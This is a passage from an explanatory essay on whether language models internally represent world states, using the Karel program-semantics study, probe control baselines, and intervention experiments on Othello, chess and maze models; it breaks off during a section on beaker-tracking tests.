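That information is not necessarily a plan. The second grid in each pair shows where the robot must end up, and the model has processed all five pairs before it writes the first command. Programs have at most ten commands, so two steps ahead is often at or near the end. A hidden state that held only the robot's situation and its destination would therefore help a probe predict the later worlds, even if the model had not chosen any command beyond the next one. If the model usually writes `move` after a turn, a probe could also learn that pattern and use it in its predictions.

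In another test, Jin and Rinard replaced the second grid in each pair with an empty one and made the model process the sampler's original program instead of writing its own. The two-layer probe's scores dropped to 56.7% one step ahead and 53.9% two steps ahead. This drop is expected because the model no longer had a destination and the coming commands were random. For the world after the last command processed, the score was still 82.5%, compared with 85.6% in the main experiment.

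The second result is better evidence for the study's central claim than anything about future states. The model had never met empty second grids in training, and it could not have copied the robot's whereabouts from them. The information must have come from the starting worlds and the commands. (The probe may still have done some of the work of combining them.)

### Grids in the training text

Ten grids picturing the simulated world precede every program, so MIT News was misleading when it reported that the model had never been exposed to that world during training. A sceptic can object that the experiment does not test learning from form alone, since the grids already connect the commands to a world.

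This is the unit-test case again, in which Bender and Koller allowed for learning only if developers had equipped the learner to interpret the tests. Jin and Rinard's model was not equipped this way, yet it learned to write correct programs, so on this point the experiment counts against Bender and Koller. It does not answer their original challenge, which was to learn meaning from code without inputs or outputs. Jin and Rinard cite a 2021 proof by Merrill and colleagues that the semantics of some programs cannot be learned from text alone, but the proof relies on strong assumptions that Jin and Rinard's experiment does not meet.

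An opposite objection is that the grids are only more symbols. The token for a robot facing north is no closer to a robot than the word `move` is, so the model has only related one kind of symbol to another. Bender and Koller make a similar point about neural networks in general. They accept that internal representations capture aspects of meaning such as similarity, but deny that these are conventional meanings, because no interpretation connects them to something outside language. In the Karel experiment, the researchers decide that a certain pattern in the hidden state stands for "facing east".

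It is hard to make both objections at once, because if the grids are mere symbols, they cannot also be the grounding that makes the experiment unfair. Whether they are symbols or grounding depends on what counts as the world. A Karel program is about an abstract grid, and a printed grid describes that world completely except for markers under the robot, whereas printed English describes the physical world only in part. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how a model can learn the semantics of programs than of how it might connect "coconut" with coconuts.

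The study's title became more cautious over time. In 2023 it was *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs*, and the abstract included the claim that language models "can learn meaning". Another conference listing from that year has the bolder title *Can Chatbots "Understand"?*. The 2024 version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, is titled *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, and its abstract uses the phrase "the formal semantics of programs" for what is represented. The new wording fits the evidence better, because the probes tested three features of a world state under one set of rules, and one can accept that result without settling what understanding is.

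### Programs without loops or conditions

Without Karel's loops and conditionals, every command in a program runs once, in order, so parts of the interpretation are very easy. To find the robot's direction, a model only has to count right turns, subtract left turns and ignore everything else.

The robot's position is harder to track, because `move` does nothing in front of a wall, so the model has to combine the direction, the current square and the obstacles. But success on straight-line programs doesn't show that the model could follow `while(noMarkersPresent)`, where the number of repetitions depends on the world. Jin acknowledged to MIT News that the language was very simple and the model relatively small, and said the team planned to study a more general setting.

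Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tested 11 large models on programs with loops and conditionals in a small version of C. They put the formal semantics in the prompt and asked for the variables' final values. The models reached up to 90% accuracy under the usual rules. Accuracy dropped by as much as 40 to 60 points when the programs became more complex or the rules changed the meaning of familiar symbols, such as by making `+` subtract. When the models had to write out the whole trace, even the best got only 35% right.

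These results show that large models could execute fairly complicated programs but had trouble doing so for long stretches or under unfamiliar rules. They don't contradict the Karel study, whose model learned one fixed set of rules from its training text. Learning thoroughly that `+` adds might itself make it harder for a model to treat `+` as subtraction. Thimmaiah and colleagues also looked only at the models' answers, so their results don't show what the hidden states contained.

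### Correlation and use

Even if the hidden states represent the robot's world, the model may not use that representation to choose its commands. Some other change in the network could improve both the representation and the share of correct programs. Rinard told MIT News that the results are consistent with the model using its representation, but that "our experiments are not designed to answer this next question."

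In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), transformers learned a simpler task than modeling Karel programs: predicting the next step of a random walker on a grid. The best possible prediction requires only a summary of the walker's situation, but the transformers represented its full position and the time elapsed. A probe can therefore find more of the world state than the predictions require. Recurrent networks, which include LSTMs, predicted equally well without representing position and time as separate coordinates.

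To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), researchers activated internal features that represented extra connections in a maze, and the models behaved as if the connections were there. Jin and Rinard instead changed the meanings of the commands, without altering the hidden states, to find out how much of the interpretation came from the probe.

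## Separating what the model encodes from what the probe learns

A probe is trained on labelled examples, so it can learn the semantics itself instead of reading them from the model's hidden state. Suppose the hidden state in the Karel experiment contained only the starting grid and a list of the commands so far, not the robot's resulting position or direction. A capable probe could still learn to answer correctly. Its training traces give the correct direction and position at every step, so it could learn that `turnRight` means a clockwise turn and apply that rule to new lists.

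Jin and Rinard call this stored-commands explanation the syntactic record hypothesis. It is hard to rule out because the starting grid and the commands together determine every later world state, so the robot's direction can be computed from any hidden state that preserves both. More generally, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe, given enough data, can learn any task from a representation that loses no information. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't show how much of the interpretation the model did before the probe was applied.

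Working out the robot's final direction from its turns takes little computation. If the compass directions are numbered clockwise from north = 0 to west = 3, a robot that starts in direction d₀ and makes r right turns and l left turns ends up facing (d₀ + r − l) mod 4. A weighted sum can compute r − l, but it can't take the remainder after division by 4. A probe with extra layers can learn to do both. The two-layer probe's large lead over the linear probe on direction could therefore arise if the model stored the turns and the probe did the arithmetic. It could also arise if the model did the arithmetic and stored the answer in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

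### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang addressed this problem by measuring how much a probe can learn on its own. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and probes that label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and used it every time the word appeared, so "table" might be labeled a past-tense verb in every sentence. Because these labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can learn them only by memorizing which label goes with each word.

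Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Some of their results, in percent:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One-layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One-layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large one-layer probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task but 21.6 points higher at memorizing. The 0.1-point advantage is therefore weak evidence that ELMo stores grammar in a complicated form. Shrinking the probe to 10 units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

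Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between two parts of a model. A linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0) than on the second (31.4). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to identify from that layer.

Control tasks are still in use, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but have well-known weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks remove the ambiguity of real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the ideal solver is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the control score reflects the probe alone. Accuracy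 on the same control task fell substantially when the network had random weights, so the score also depends on the hidden states.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure that doesn't require tuning the probe for selectivity. The measure is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A probe that must memorize a lot needs more bits, even if it eventually becomes accurate.

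Another confounder is the general quality of the hidden states. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) notes that better hidden states can raise both a grammar probe's score and the model's performance on grammar tests, without one explaining the other. It therefore uses a control probe that predicts similarities between words of the same part of speech, a property chosen to be unrelated to sentence structure. If the control probe's score also predicts performance on the grammar tests, the grammar probe's success at predicting it is less informative. The same confounder could affect the Karel model, whose probe scores and share of correct programs rose together.

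None of this tests the stored-commands explanation. Applying Hewitt and Liang's method literally would mean giving each of the five commands a fixed random label. A probe could then succeed by identifying the latest command, without interpreting anything. Another option is to assign each world state a random direction and position, but Jin and Rinard note that this destroys the structure of the program. No rule would connect the label after three commands to the label after four, so a probe couldn't compute the labels even from a perfect list of commands. It would do badly whether the model had interpreted the program or only stored it.

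### Changing what the commands mean

A useful control for the Karel model needs labels that are wrong for the language but still follow from the commands by simple rules. Jin and Rinard get such labels by applying an alternative semantics, which changes what the commands mean, to the same programs. They run each program again from the same starting grid to get a new trace, then train a new probe to predict the world states in that trace from the hidden states they had already recorded.

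The new rules must meet two requirements. They may only reassign meanings that already exist in the language, so no command may start to mean "jump three squares diagonally". They must also leave unchanged how commands combine, so each command still acts on the world that the previous one produced. When both requirements are met, a probe should learn the new rules about as easily as the old ones if the hidden states contain only a list of commands.

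If the hidden states instead contain the robot's actual direction and position, the new probe has to convert "facing east", for example, into the direction the robot would have faced under the other rules. It will lose accuracy wherever this conversion is difficult.

Jin and Rinard tried two alternatives. One exchanges `turnLeft` and `turnRight` and leaves the rest alone. The other reassigns everything: `move` turns the robot left, `turnRight` moves it forward, `turnLeft` turns it right, `putMarker` turns it left and `pickMarker` turns it right. Here is the earlier example, `move, turnRight, move, putMarker`, under all three sets of rules:

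| After | Usual rules | Left and right exchanged | Larger reassignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | column 2, row 1, north | column 2, row 1, north | column 2, row 1, north |
| `move` | column 2, row 2, north | column 2, row 2, north | column 2, row 1, west |
| `turnRight` | column 2, row 2, east | column 2, row 2, west | column 1, row 1, west |
| `move` | column 3, row 2, east | column 1, row 2, west | column 1, row 1, south |
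| `putMarker` | column 3, row 2, east | column 1, row 2, west | column 1, row 1, east |

With left and right exchanged, the marker lands at column 1, row 2 instead of column 3, row 2. Under the larger reassignment, the robot never puts down a marker.

The scores below are for the current world state at the end of training and use the same combined measure of direction, position and obstacle as before. The drop from the score under the usual rules is in brackets.

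| Probe | Usual rules | Left and right exchanged | Larger reassignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 (5.9) | 53.1 (10.1) |
| One-layer | 79.1 | 76.7 (2.3) | 66.7 (12.4) |
| Two-layer | 82.3 | 80.6 (1.7) | 76.1 (6.2) |

Every probe did worse under the alternative rules, as expected if the hidden states favour the real ones. The small drops in the middle column are also expected, because exchanging left and right on an open grid mirrors the robot's path. A probe that can read the robot's true situation and starting direction can therefore work out the mirrored situation, and a more powerful probe should do this more easily. The larger reassignment offers no similarly simple way to work out the altered situation from the true one.

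The control also corrects for the misleadingly high probe scores from the repetitive phase of training. At one point in that phase, the model answered every set of grids with nine `pickMarker` commands. Probes for the exchanged rules scored about as well, so the difference between the two scores was close to zero. The nine-command program could not have produced a difference, because `pickMarker` means the same thing under both sets of rules.

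Jin and Rinard reject the stored-commands explanation because of these drops and their statistical significance. However, the p-values are for the correlation across checkpoints between the drop and the share of correct programs, so they don't measure how much a drop of 1.7 points might vary from one training run to another. For the two-layer probe under the larger reassignment, the correlation for the current state was not significant (p = 0.169).

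### Why the drops are hard to interpret

The model had already processed final grids produced by the usual rules, so its hidden states can contain information about the real outcome that it copied from them. Near the end of a program, a probe for the usual rules can use the printed final direction directly, while a probe for the exchanged rules has to convert it first. This would lower the second probe's accuracy even if the model had not interpreted the program.

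When Jin and Rinard used empty final grids and the sampler's programs, the drop from exchanging left and right almost disappeared, which suggests that the problem is serious. For the current state, the drop was 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 points for the linear, one-layer and two-layer probes. For the world after the last command processed, which doesn't depend on a random command still to come, it was 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 points. Since they changed both the grids and the programs, it isn't clear which change mattered more.

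The larger reassignment still lowered the probes' scores for the current state by 7.0, 12.2 and 12.5 points, but its labels may be harder to predict. Under the usual rules, two of the five commands turn the robot, and the two marker commands affect none of the properties the probes predict. Under the reassignment, four of the five commands turn it. After one random command, always guessing the starting direction is right 60% of the time under the usual rules, while under the reassignment no fixed guess relative to the starting direction is right more than 40% of the time.

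The breakdown by property fits this explanation. With the final grids blanked, the linear probe's drop after two commands was 25.4 points for direction, 3.6 for position and 1.0 for the obstacle. Most of the loss is in direction, the property that the reassignment makes more changeable. But a model that encodes the real direction would also produce a large drop in this property, so the breakdown isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

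Jin and Rinard describe both problems themselves in *Latent Causal Probing*. In the main text, they write that the earlier baselines "fail to satisfy the requirements of a valid baseline". They are more careful in the appendix, where they write that they hadn't verified the requirements in the earlier study and that the larger reassignment could have made the task harder. Exchanging left and right doesn't make the task harder, but the final grid undermined that baseline.

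### A stricter comparison

The ideal way to separate the model's contribution from the probe's is to train a second model on text produced under different rules. Let acc(A, B) be the probe's accuracy when the model is trained on text produced under rules A and the probe is trained and tested under rules B. If M is the real set of rules and M′ is an alternative, the model's contribution is acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M), because only the model's training differs between the two terms.

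Training a second model is expensive, so Jin and Rinard look for conditions under which a second probe is enough. They call M′ a valid baseline if

1. acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M), and
2. acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M).

The first condition ensures that the alternative task is no harder when the model learned from matching text. The second says the same about the two mismatched cases. Now suppose that acc(M, M) is greater than acc(M, M′), which one can check with a single model and two probes. Then:

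- acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M) ≥ acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′) > 0, by condition 2
- acc(M′, M′) − acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′) > 0, by condition 1

So training on text from the real rules helps a probe for the real rules, and training on text from the alternative rules would help a probe for the alternative rules. (The printed proof also ranks these two contributions by size. That ranking doesn't follow from the conditions, but the result doesn't need it.)

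The conditions involve a model trained under M′, but nobody has trained one. Jin and Rinard appeal to symmetry instead. In their main baseline, `turnRight` turns the robot left, `turnLeft` moves it forward and `move` turns it right, while the marker commands keep their meanings. All commands are equally common in random programs, so renaming these three converts a corpus written under M′ into one written under M. The two sides of condition 1 should therefore be equal, apart from chance differences between training runs. If M′ only swaps two commands, the same renaming shows that the two sides of condition 2 should be equal too. The three-way rotation also requires reflecting the grid, which makes the two sides nearly equal.

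The new experiment also removes the leak from the final grids. Jin and Rinard replace each final grid with a second copy of the starting grid, and they use random programs of 1 to 15 commands instead of the model's own. Nothing in the text the model processes now reveals what the commands do, so if a hidden state fits the real rules better, that must be because of what the model learned in training.

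### States that the text determines and states that it leaves free

The same paper distinguishes two kinds of intermediate world state. A state is bound if every set of rules that fits the training text gives it the same value. It is free if two sets of rules can fit the text but give it different values, as with the rules in which `putMarker` sends the robot to a random square and `turnRight` brings it back.

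Jin and Rinard treat the worlds after 6 to 10 commands as bound, because such worlds appear in the training text as final grids. The worlds after 1 to 5 and after 11 to 15 commands are free. The paper gives the length of the training programs as 5 to 9 commands in one passage and 6 to 10 in another. The second range matches the bound states and the earlier study.

The label "bound" depends on the assumption that the model saw every combination of starting grid and program. This is not literally true, because there are far more possible programs than the corpus's reported one million examples. For most of the longer programs, the model had to generalize to reach the right world, even when that world counts as bound.

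Training and testing a probe on the same group of worlds measures what it can extract from the hidden states. Testing it on the other group measures whether the representation also applies there. Transfer from bound to free worlds is more interesting than the reverse because it shows whether the model extends the real rules to worlds that the text didn't determine.

With the three-way rotation as the baseline, the differences were positive by the end of training for all three probes and all four combinations. These are the approximate figures for probes that trained and tested on the same group, with accuracies in percent:

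| Worlds | Probe | Accuracy under the real rules | Lead over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | One-layer | 48 | 12 points |
| Bound | Two-layer | 51 | 15 points |
| Free | One-layer | 52 | 4 points |
| Free | Two-layer | 58 | 7 points |

The probes were more accurate on the free worlds, but their lead over the baseline was smaller there. This is likely because the free worlds include those after the first few commands, when the robot hasn't gone far and its situation is easier to guess. The evidence for the model's contribution is therefore weaker on the free worlds, and the higher raw accuracy there doesn't show that the model represents them better.

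By the derivation above, the lead of 15 points is a minimum for the model's contribution, so some of the other 36 points may also come from the model rather than the probe. A probe for the wrong rules can also use information the model has computed, for instance by converting the true position into the alternative one, which reduces the lead.

Exchanging left and right satisfies the conditions for a valid baseline, but the lead was about zero, which shows how uninformative this minimum can be. Jin and Rinard attribute the null result to the similarity of the mirrored labels. Swapping `move` and `turnLeft`, by contrast, gave nearly the same results as the rotation, and Jin and Rinard hold that one positive result from a valid baseline is enough to accept the hypothesis.

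That is right as a point about the proof's logic, but the null result still limits the conclusion. Suppose the hidden states recorded only whether the robot was facing forwards, backwards or sideways relative to its starting direction. Swapping left and right would not change this information, so the lead would be zero, but swapping `move` and `turnLeft` could still produce a positive lead. The model presumably distinguishes left from right somewhere, since it generates correct programs when given the final grids, but this comparison doesn't detect it.

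A positive lead means that learning from the real rules shaped the hidden states to suit those rules. It doesn't prove that the model has computed the complete world state, because a model that had done only part of the interpretation, such as keeping a running tally of turns, could pass the same test. The result rules out the pure version of the stored-commands explanation, in which the model keeps a neutral list and the probe does all the interpretation, but not a mixed version in which the model does some of it.

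The method depends on knowing how the text would have looked under other rules. This is easy for the robot, because the experimenter can rerun the interpreter. Jin and Rinard see no obvious equivalent for parts of speech, because nobody can say what English would look like if a familiar noun were an adverb. Their proof also requires the alternative rules to produce different text, because the two contributions could not both be positive if M and M′ produced the same text.

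### Shuffled text and predictions registered in advance

Very small models take little compute to retrain, so researchers can measure the effect of the training text directly. A small 2026 study by a single researcher did this with transformers of 0.27 to 13 million parameters in seven domains: Othello games, Bach's music, city routes, flight records, a sequence puzzle from algebra, mazes and web server logs. An AI system wrote most of the code, and the results are averages over five training runs.

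The researcher trained models on three versions of each corpus: the real text, a version with the tokens shuffled within each sequence, and a version with the tokens shuffled across the whole corpus. Sequences in the second version kept their tokens but no longer followed the rules of the domain. The third version also lost the information about which tokens belong together. If a probe scores 85% on a model trained on the real text and 80% on a model trained on the second version, it is mostly detecting which tokens are present. Probing an untrained network shows how much a probe can extract before the network has learned anything.

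A model can pass the shuffled-corpus control without tracking anything along the route. For the city routes, a probe that located the current position on a coarse grid did 51 to 55 points better on the trained model than on an untrained one. After shuffling across the whole corpus, the advantage was one point. But when the researcher transplanted hidden states from one route into another, nearly four-fifths of the effect on the model's predictions was available from the vectors for single tokens, before the network had combined any context. Places that often appear close together in routes had similar vectors, and shuffling destroys that pattern as well.

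The study is also notable for preregistration, which means publishing a prediction before collecting the results that could refute it. Researchers have a lot of freedom in choosing the layer, probe and control for a probing experiment. In *Latent Causal Probing*, the lead was up to 15 points over one valid baseline and about zero over the other. A prediction with a fixed threshold makes it harder to pick a favourable option afterwards.

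The hypothesis was that a model encodes a property exactly when it needs that property to predict the next token. A model that completes a path through a maze needs the current square and the goal, but not the square where the path began. The registered prediction was that a probe for the starting square would score at most 10 percentage points higher on the trained model than on an untrained one. The prediction failed because the probe scored 20% on the trained model and 5% on the untrained one, a difference of 15 points.

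The researcher then weakened the hypothesis. Transformers can copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so properties that appear directly in the text might persist whether or not the model needs them. A property that the model has to compute from several tokens should still be absent if it is useless for prediction. The researcher registered two predictions to test this on web server logs. The first was that a probe could read the size of a session's first response later in the session, and it did, with a lead of 17 points. The second was that a probe could not read the number of large responses so far, but it did, with a lead of 29 points.

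That count tends to grow as a session goes on, so a probe might get it partly right just by detecting how far along the session is. After the researcher controlled for position, which was not part of the original plan, the lead was still 22 points, above the registered limit of 10. The researcher did not directly check that the maze and log models produced valid continuations, and had evidence only that they had not overfitted.

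The failures are weak evidence about how large language models work, because the models tested were so small. They are consistent, though, with the grid-walker experiments, in which transformers also encoded more than prediction required.

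## Whether the model uses the world state it encodes

A probe can find information in a hidden state that the network never uses. Each layer of a transformer adds to the hidden state it receives from the layer below, and the top layer's hidden state determines the next-token probabilities. Suppose a few of the numbers in the Karel model's hidden state record the robot's direction, but the later layers give those numbers no weight. A probe could still read the direction, but scrambling those numbers wouldn't change the programs the model writes.

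To test whether a model uses the world state it encodes, researchers keep the text the same, change the hidden state so that it encodes a different world state, and let the model finish its prediction. The prediction should change to fit the new world state if the model relies on that encoding, and should stay the same if the model predicts from the text in some other way.

When an edit fails, the model may be ignoring the information, but a second copy may also survive elsewhere in the network, or the edited activations may be unlike any that the later layers normally receive. An edit succeeds only if the new prediction is correct for the altered world, since any large enough edit will change the prediction somehow.

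### Editing an Othello board

Othello suits this test because changing one disc changes the legal moves, and the rules determine exactly how. If Black opens at C5, the white disc at D5 lies between two black discs and turns black, which leaves White with a single disc at E4. White can then reply at C4, C6 or E6. If D5 were still white, C6 would be illegal, while B5, D3 and F5 would become legal. White always has exactly one disc after Black's first move, so no real game reaches that board, and a model that switches to the new set of moves can't be recalling a transcript.

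Li and colleagues made edits of this kind to the eight-layer, 25-million-parameter model they had trained on random legal games. They first trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer. A two-layer probe got the error down to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

They then used the two-layer probe in reverse. Training a probe means adjusting it until its answers match the board. Li and colleagues froze the probe and adjusted the hidden state x instead, in small steps:

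x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's output is from the altered board, and α sets the size of the step. They edited only the hidden state at the latest move, first after the fourth layer and then after each later one, because the later layers also use information that the first edit didn't change. In one example, the layer right after the first edit turned the disc back to its original colour, and the change held only after further edits. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) notes that editing a single layer also had some effect. It compares the hidden state to scratch paper that many layers write on and read from.

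To score an edit, Li and colleagues counted the legal moves on the altered board and took that many of the model's top-ranked moves. They counted as errors the illegal moves on this list and the legal moves missing from it. Across 1,000 boards reachable by legal play, the edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. Across 1,000 unreachable boards, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Each illegal move on the list displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs. With the edit, at least 94% of the reachable boards and 97% of the unreachable ones therefore had no errors.

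Li and colleagues also edited the squares of a board one at a time and recorded how much the probability of the model's top move fell. In almost all cases, the squares that mattered were the ones that made the move legal.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

The two-layer probe might have computed part of the board state itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt by changing the labels. They trained linear probes on the same model to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). Accuracy rose from about 75% with black and white labels to 99.6%.

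The old black and white labels were hard for a linear probe because "mine" means black on Black's turns and white on White's. No weighted sum of ownership and turn can express that rule, but a probe with an extra layer can. The earlier two-layer probe probably did this conversion, which is much simpler than working out the board. The large gap between linear and two-layer probes on the Karel robot's direction could have a similar explanation.

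Linear coding also makes the edit simpler. To turn a disc from "theirs" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" vector for that square to the hidden state at every layer. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" vector. These are the average errors per board:

| Edit | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc, reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
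| Change a disc, unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Change a disc in the second half of the game (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.99 | 0.11 |

In the second half of the game, from about move 30, the correct list of legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. The same happened when Nanda and colleagues required only 90% of the board to be right, or only the squares that made the moves legal. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so the model may be able to predict them from simpler cues. Editing the encoded board still worked at that stage, so the board contributes to the prediction, but a successful edit doesn't rule out contributions from other computations.

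### Agreement between seven models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the Othello experiment to seven language models, from GPT-2 to newer ones such as LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They trained each to predict moves and reported up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding".

Despite its name, the method compares two models with each other, not with the true board. It looks for a mapping that lines up one model's board features with the other's, without using a list of which features correspond. A high score means the two sets of features have much the same structure.

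Agreement among seven models makes it less likely that the findings are a quirk of one network. But two models could also agree because both learned the same move statistics, such as which squares players tend to fill one after another. Yuan and Søgaard didn't edit the boards, so their study gives no evidence about whether the models use them.

### The local-rules objection

The board that the model encodes affects its moves. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on the forum LessWrong, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue that the model more likely applies many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, than runs something like a compact Othello program.

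Some of these rules help build the model's encoding of the board. In effect, one of them says that if a player has just placed a disc at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are marked as "theirs". The rule does not depend on who owns B4 and C4, so it gives the wrong answer when either is "mine", and later layers have to correct it. Lin and colleagues also saw the encoded state of many squares change back and forth from layer to layer, as one would expect if many fallible rules were adding up.

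Other rules determine the legal moves from the board. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. There are 1,036 such patterns, or 15 to 18 for each square. Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that each detect, with almost no errors, a group of patterns permitting the same move. Switching off neurons of this type in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5% and hardly changed the probabilities of moves to other squares. Some neurons respond mainly to the move number, which is a useful cue because corners are rarely legal early in the game.

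Lin and colleagues call the bag of heuristics their best guess and don't rule out that the model also contains a single compact algorithm.

Readers replied in the comments that a transformer could hardly work any other way. Which discs a move flips depends on who owned them before, and that depends on all the earlier flips. A person handles this by updating the board after every move. A transformer can't use the finished board from one move to build the next in the same layers, because each layer can use only what the layers below it produced at earlier moves. With eight layers and games of up to 60 moves, the model has to take shortcuts. Another reader observed that an ordinary program for checking legal moves would also look like a mass of unrelated local checks if all its steps ran at once.

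The objection is therefore compatible with an encoded board, and Lin and colleagues' own analysis relies on one. It bears more on how reliably the model builds that board. An edit supplies the altered board directly, so it tests only the step from board to moves. A model could pass every such test and still build the wrong board in an unusual game. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model may occasionally rank an illegal move first because the rules handle some rare cases badly.

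In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how much of each neuron's activity the rules explain by fitting a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to that activity. In one of the later layers, trees at most four questions deep explained more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When Singh and colleagues replaced well-fitted neurons with their trees, the model still predicted legal moves accurately, but removing the neurons sharply reduced its accuracy.

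They also switched off the neurons for one line pattern at a time. For squares outside the central block, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 8% where a different pattern did. The rules clearly affect the predictions, but in most positions the move kept at least a tenth of its probability without the neurons that were supposed to support it, so the trees miss part of the mechanism. Singh and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Maar, which found circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move and don't fit the local-rules account.

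Papers also disagree about what to call the encoded board. *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of Othello variants in which the same moves lead to different boards, counts any internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the state as a world model. A representation that the network ignores could meet that standard. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the network shows a form of understanding because edits to the encoded board systematically change the moves it predicts. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts this if "understanding" means only using the board to predict Othello moves. It denies that the label "world model" supports any broader conclusion, for instance that the system could acquire another such representation.

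### Deleting a chess piece

Edits had worked poorly on an Othello model trained on human games, which raised the possibility that they work well only on models trained on random games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected instead that the human Othello dataset was too small, and trained transformers on 16 million human chess games. A linear probe on the larger model (50 million parameters) identified the contents of a square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network.

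In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen picked a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece on that square from the hidden state, leaving the game record unchanged. Karvonen sampled five moves per position and checked whether they were legal on a board with that piece removed. For the larger model, 92.0% of moves were legal with the edit, compared with 40.5% without it. The illegal moves made without the edit were typically moves of the removed piece.

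An edit that merely discouraged the model from moving that piece could explain much of this gain, but not all of it. The share of moves that were legal on the real board fell from 99.9% to 85.4%, while 92.0% were legal on the altered board, so at least 6.6% of the moves were legal only on the altered board. For example, moving a queen to the square where the deleted pawn still stands according to the text makes sense only if the model treats that square as empty. However, in an example that Karvonen shows, the edit also made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's readings.

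Karvonen used the same method on the players' skill, which the transcripts do not include. Adding a vector for high skill raised the larger model's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. In games from the normal starting position, it rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Karvonen suggests that after random opening moves the model predicts the moves weak players would make, and that adding the vector counteracts this.

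### Opening a wall in a maze

In the maze experiments, the text lists every connection between neighbouring squares, then the start and the goal, and the model writes the shortest path. The model therefore doesn't have to infer the maze's layout, but it may still store the layout in a form that later layers can use.

In *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues used linear probes to read an entire maze from the hidden state at a single token. It remained unclear whether the model used this information, and attempts to edit the encoded maze with the probes' vectors had little success.

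*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, by Spies and colleagues, offers a reason why a vector that is good for reading a property can be a poor tool for changing it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a long list. In a model they call Stan, two features together represented each connection, one specific to that connection and one shared by all connections. A probe's vector mixes the two, so an edit along it also disturbs the shared feature.

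With the features separated, Spies and colleagues could switch on the feature for a connection that the text didn't contain. In 35% of cases, Stan then wrote the path that would be correct if that connection existed. The rate is modest, but Stan solved 96.6% of ordinary mazes, so it would rarely have written a path through a wall by accident.

Switching connections off was less effective, and it never worked for Stan. Stan may still use its encoding of the maze, because the test required a text with one more connection than usual, and Stan couldn't solve mazes with longer lists of connections than those in its training data. However, Stan could sometimes handle an extra connection that came from the edit rather than the text.

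### Beakers and boxes

The evidence is weaker for models that learned from ordinary text. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) studied BART and T5, two now long-outdated language models. In one test, Alchemy, a text gives the contents of several beakers and then instructions to drain, pour or mix them. They fine-tuned the models to predict the next instruction, then trained linear probes to read each beaker's final contents.

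The probes were correct for about 75% of the beakers, compared with 62.7% for assuming that nothing had changed since the start. They got every beaker right in only 7.6% of cases for BART and 14.3% for T5.

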